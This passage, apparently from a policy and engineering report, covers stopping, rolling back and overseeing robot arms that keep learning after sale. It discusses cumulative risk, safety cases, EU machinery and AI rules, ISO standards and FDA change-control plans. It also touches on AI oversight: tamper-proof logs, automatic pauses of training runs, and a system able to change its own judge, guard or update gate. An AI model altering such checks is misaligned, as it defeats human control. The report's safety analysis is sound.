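Stopping an arm and stopping its training require separate mechanisms. The arm's stop has to work within a fraction of a second and leave the arm where it won't fall or drop its load. The training stop has to halt training jobs and prevent waiting updates from reaching any robot. A useful test would trigger both stops at random moments, including halfway through an update, and measure the arm's stopping distance under the current version of the model.

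OpenAI's monitoring rules for training language models allow much more time. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. A robot arm running at 50 commands per second would execute 90,000 commands in that time. A 30-minute limit might be short enough for stopping an overnight training job, provided the new version can't enter service in the meantime.

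On physical robots, people have interrupted individual attempts during HIL-SERL's training, and ENPIRE automatically ended attempts that crossed a safety limit. These results are evidence that individual attempts can be stopped, but they don't show that a team could halt a whole fleet's learning, remove an update from every robot and confirm that no copy remained.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the software. An old grasping policy may not work with a newer world model or memory format, so the team has to restore a compatible set of components. Even then, rollback can't repair a crushed object, and an old policy may fail with a worn gripper. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that limits on trials and a stopping mechanism must be in place before an update goes into service.

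### Where human attention helps most

People can't watch every attempt at scale, but they are still needed to handle unfamiliar failures. According to Luo and colleagues, human attention is most valuable before an irreversible contact, in a situation the policy wasn't trained on, when measures of success conflict, and when the system proposes changing a component that affects safety.

Suppose a robot makes 500 grasps a day and a person has an hour to review them. At one minute each, the person could check 60. If the camera detects a success but the force sensor detects a slip in ten of the 500 grasps, a random sample of 60 would include about one of those ten on average. Reviewing all ten first would leave 50 minutes for a random sample, which is still necessary because both sensors may miss the same failure.

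ThriftyDAgger lets the robot ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar or failure seems likely. It sets the thresholds for asking based on how many interventions people can provide. This saves human attention, but Zhou and colleagues warn that such methods don't ensure that help arrives before danger. A person who takes five minutes to respond can review an update or free a jammed mug, but can't prevent a collision half a second away.

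Fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean less human work, because people may spend the time they save on labelling outcomes, calibrating sensors and reviewing updates. Luo and colleagues recommend recording these jobs separately, along with who has authority to respond and how quickly they can act.

### Adding up the risk over many rounds

Safety in one round doesn't imply safety over a year. If the probability of a harmful event in round k is at most δₖ, the probability of at least one over K rounds is at most

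δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

If each of fifty rounds carries a risk of at most 1%, the total risk is at most 50%. If the rounds were independent and each carried exactly a 1% risk, the total would be about 39%. The 50% limit still holds when the rounds affect one another, provided each round's 1% bound accounts for what happened in earlier rounds.

Limiting the total risk requires a much stricter limit on each attempt. In a round of 100 attempts, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per attempt adds up to about 1%. Establishing that rate takes 30,000 clean episodes, yet it would still permit a large total risk over 50 such rounds. Keeping the total at 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 500,000, or 1.5 million clean episodes without a guard. Rejected trials, recoveries and resets add further risk.

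### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) makes a similar proposal for language models. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal, and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because new capabilities can bring unexpected behaviour.

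The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include records that agents can't alter and a system that alerts someone and automatically pauses the affected run. Both would be useful when a coding agent runs a robot's training loop. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

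The main difference for robots is containment. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, and the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A robot that practises on hardware is already acting in the physical world, so isolating its computer doesn't protect people within its reach, though a fence or an empty room can. One advantage of a robot arm is that engineers can measure and physically limit its speed, force and reach, whereas they have no comparable measure of everything a coding agent might do.

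### What each change voids

A safety case goes out of date when the tests supporting it do. Luo and colleagues recommend recording, for each change, which safeguards depend on it, what the team rechecked and which hazards remain. The table applies their analysis, and a similar one by Zhou and colleagues, to a robot arm.

| Change | Evidence it can void | Recheck before unsupervised use |
|---|---|---|
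| Policy | Count of harmless episodes; scores on old skills; failure detector's false-alarm rate | Run fresh safety trials, retest old skills and recalibrate the detector on the new policy |
| Action scale or controller | Speed and force limits in the old units; barrier function's assumptions | Measure actual speed, force, delay and stopping distance |
| Camera or other sensor | Judge's accuracy; estimated distance to people and objects | Compare readings with independent measurements and retest the judge |
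| World model | Agreement between imagined and real outcomes | Compare its predictions with new physical trials, including failures |
| Success judge or reward | Success rates and training labels from the old judge | Test it on protected outcomes and rescore a sample of old attempts |
| Memory, skills or reset routine | Evidence that attempts start and end in safe, recoverable states | Test handovers, resets and recovery separately |
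| Gripper, wear or workspace | Results that depend on friction, force, reach or the positions of people | Repeat safety and skill tests on the hardware, even if the software is unchanged |
| Training code or update gate | Error budget; separation of permissions; evidence that the stops work | Check permissions and stops from outside the loop, and compare the versions that the old and new procedures produce |

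## What do laws and standards require of robots that keep learning?

European law allows a robot to keep learning after it is sold, and in most cases the manufacturer doesn't need outside approval for each new version. The requirements depend mainly on whether the learning part performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a hand comes close, and on whether the manufacturer planned for the change.

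As of December 2026, a 2006 directive still governs machinery in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace it on 20 January 2027. Dealers may keep selling machines that entered the market under the directive before that date. The Regulation also applies to companies that build robots for their own use. It exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, which may cover some experimental robots but not one that works in a warehouse.

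### Which learning parts need an outside assessor?

The Regulation describes machines that learn as having "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" but doesn't define the term. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, contrast such systems with software that can't learn or evolve and only executes certain automated functions. A policy that retrains every week is clearly self-evolving, but a network that the manufacturer trained before sale and then froze is harder to classify, because it is a product of machine learning that no longer changes.

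Self-evolving systems need third-party assessment only if they use machine learning to ensure a safety function. This applies both to safety components sold separately and to systems built into a machine. If the system is built in, the assessor examines only that system, not the whole machine. The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. The recitals give these systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data as the reasons for the stricter treatment.

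Ordinary robot arms are not on the list of machines that need special procedures, so the manufacturer's own assessment is enough to sell an arm with a fixed guard, even if its grasping policy retrains every week. It is not enough if the guard itself keeps learning. This division works well if the guard protects people whatever the policy does, but less well if the guard's test results are valid only for the policy's old behaviour. For example, the arm might become so fast with practice that it can no longer stop in time.

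A frozen network that detects people may also need assessment by a notified body. Manufacturers of devices that detect people can do their own assessment only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Regulation as of August 2026.

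### Limits on learning, and what the robot must record

The manufacturer must cover in its risk assessment the software updates it foresees at the time of sale, and the hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way. The control system of a self-evolving machine must keep it within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command.

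The Regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, by the machine or an operator, that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this explicitly includes changes during the learning phase. Read literally, this is very strict, because almost any change to a robot's policy could lead to a hazard in some situation. But where the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the Regulation requires only that the machine come as close as possible.

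The record-keeping duties concentrate on safety software:

| Record | How long |
|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | One year after collection |
| Evidence of changes to the installed software or its configuration | No period given in the clause |

The first two records serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine meets the requirements. A policy retrained every week for five years behind an unchanged guard would go through about 260 versions without any upload of safety software. The machine would have to collect evidence that its software had changed, but these clauses don't require anyone to keep the rollouts, the success labels or the version of the judge that assigned those labels. An investigator might therefore learn when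 the policy changed but be unable to find out why it became dangerous.

### When is retraining a substantial modification?

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again, unless they are a non-professional who modified it for their own use. The European Union defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change, made after the machine was put on the market or into service, that meets three conditions. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It also requires either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong.

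The table applies this definition to an arm that retrains every week.

| Change | Substantial modification? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the grasping policy as planned, behind a fixed guard | No | The original risk assessment has to cover the evolution |
| The manufacturer retrains a learned guard as planned | No | A notified body is involved, and may have to approve the changes |
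| A warehouse adds its own training code; the arm gets faster and needs a new detection device and a modified safety control system | Yes, if the manufacturer did not foresee it | The warehouse takes on the manufacturer's duties |
| The same code makes the arm faster, but restoring the old policy removes the danger | Probably not | The definition doesn't trigger a new assessment |

As the last case shows, the definition can miss a bad update that increases the risk to people, because the obvious repair is often to undo the update, which requires no new guard. The manufacturer must still correct, withdraw or recall a robot it sold if it has reason to believe that the robot doesn't meet the requirements, and must inform the authorities if there is a risk to people. But somebody has to notice the problem first. The definition also has no rule for adding up many small changes, each too minor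 to need new protection.

The risk assessment depends heavily on how precisely the manufacturer describes the planned changes. "The robot will improve with use" would be a poor basis for an assessment, but an assessor could check the robot against a speed limit, a list of tasks and a fixed workspace.

The choice of procedure also affects how easily a manufacturer can update a learned guard. In a type-examination, the notified body examines the design and a specimen, then issues a certificate valid for up to five years. Every later change that may affect the machine's conformity needs additional approval, so a guard that retrains weekly could need 52 approvals a year. Under full quality assurance, the notified body instead approves and audits the manufacturer's system for design and testing. This seems better suited to frequent updates, although it relies more on the manufacturer's own tests.

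### The AI Act and the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with continued learning more directly. As adopted, its Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. A robot that trains on failures it has mislabelled as successes has a closely related problem. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment.

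The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, largely removed machinery from this regime to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Machinery was the only one of twelve product sectors treated this way, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. The European Commission now has to add the relevant AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

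Those acts must reflect the AI Act's core technical requirements, including Article 15, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. They do not have to reflect Article 43, so unless the Commission goes further than required, the Machinery Regulation's own definition will still determine when a learning robot needs a new assessment. That definition is narrower than the AI Act's, under which an unplanned change can trigger a new assessment if it affects the system's compliance, even if no one has to add a guard.

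It is also unclear whether a grasping policy could count as a safety component, which would make it potentially high-risk. The Omnibus recitals exclude systems intended solely for functions such as automation or performance optimisation. But according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the new definition still includes systems whose failure could endanger health and safety. A policy that moves a heavy arm near people is intended for automation but can injure someone if it fails, so it could be read as either excluded or included.

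Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection until 2028. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and keeps no record that would explain the failure. The concern is reasonable, but moving machinery out of the AI Act is not the only cause of the delay, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products to August 2028. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require safety systems to record data on their decisions. The regulation's larger gaps concern the quality of training data and the management of learning over time, and the delegated acts are supposed to fill them.

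Until machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the AI requirements. Social Europe points out that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

### Do the technical standards assume a fixed controller?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. The standard relies on validated safety functions, such as a speed limit, and on a risk assessment for a particular application. It doesn't rely on the task program staying the same, since factories reprogram robots all the time. A policy that learns within fixed limits can therefore fit this approach, but a safety function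 that rewrites itself fits badly because its validation applies only to the tested version.

Robots that balance, such as humanoids, need different rules because cutting the power can make them fall on someone. ISO 25785-1, still in draft in 2025, is meant for industrial mobile robots that actively keep themselves stable. The balance controller in such a robot helps protect people, so retraining it can change how safely the robot stops. A fixed guard that switches off the motors can't fully solve this, so the standard has to address whether a controller may change after testing and, if so, which tests must be repeated.

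ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, gives guidance on AI in functional safety, the field that deals with systems people rely on to prevent accidents. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. It classifies uses of AI by their role in a safety function and by how far existing methods can show that the technology is safe. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to develop the report into a specification.

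IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, permits changes to safety software but requires engineers to analyse the effects of each change and repeat the affected tests. This process depends on a series of fixed versions with checks in between. It could accommodate weekly retraining if the checks take less than a week. It could not cover a guard that adjusts its weights continuously while people work beside it, because no version would stay fixed long enough to test.

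### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve future changes to medical devices that use AI. A December 2022 law allows manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan describes the intended modifications, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the modifications described in it without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

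A similar plan for the arm might permit weekly retraining on new grasps, with a fixed guard, a maximum speed and a fixed list of objects. It would state the tests each version must pass, the largest acceptable loss of old skills, and what happens after a failed test. It would not permit changes to the success judge, the guard or the update gate. The plan would spell out what the Machinery Regulation covers only with the words "foreseen or planned".

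The testing is harder to carry over to robots. A developer of software that reads X-rays can run every new version on the same stored images. Recordings of a robot's old policy can't show what a new policy will do, because the robot's actions determine what it sees next. Each version therefore needs new physical trials, and one robot can't complete enough of them in a week to rule out rare harm. A plan that allows weekly updates would have to rely on a fixed guard to protect against such harm.

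Robot foundation models are also harder to describe in advance than a medical device with a stated use, such as finding a particular disease, because a robot that accepts written instructions may receive a task that nobody listed. The FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas under the Machinery Regulation the manufacturer of an arm with a fixed guard would usually assess its own plan. Copying the format of the FDA's plans without the outside review would omit an important part of the precedent.

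### Developers' own thresholds

AI companies' frontier safety frameworks measure a different kind of self-improvement. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for how much a model speeds up AI research. The lower threshold is roughly the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for accelerating or automating AI research and development.

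An arm that retrains every week on its own grasps would not come near these thresholds, even if its new versions entered service faster than anyone could test them. A coding agent that rewrites the arm's training code might be built on a model that crosses one, but the model would cross it because of its general research ability, not its access to a robot. A threshold for self-improving robots would have to measure other things, such as how many updates enter service between full safety tests, or whether the system can change its own judge, guard or update gate.
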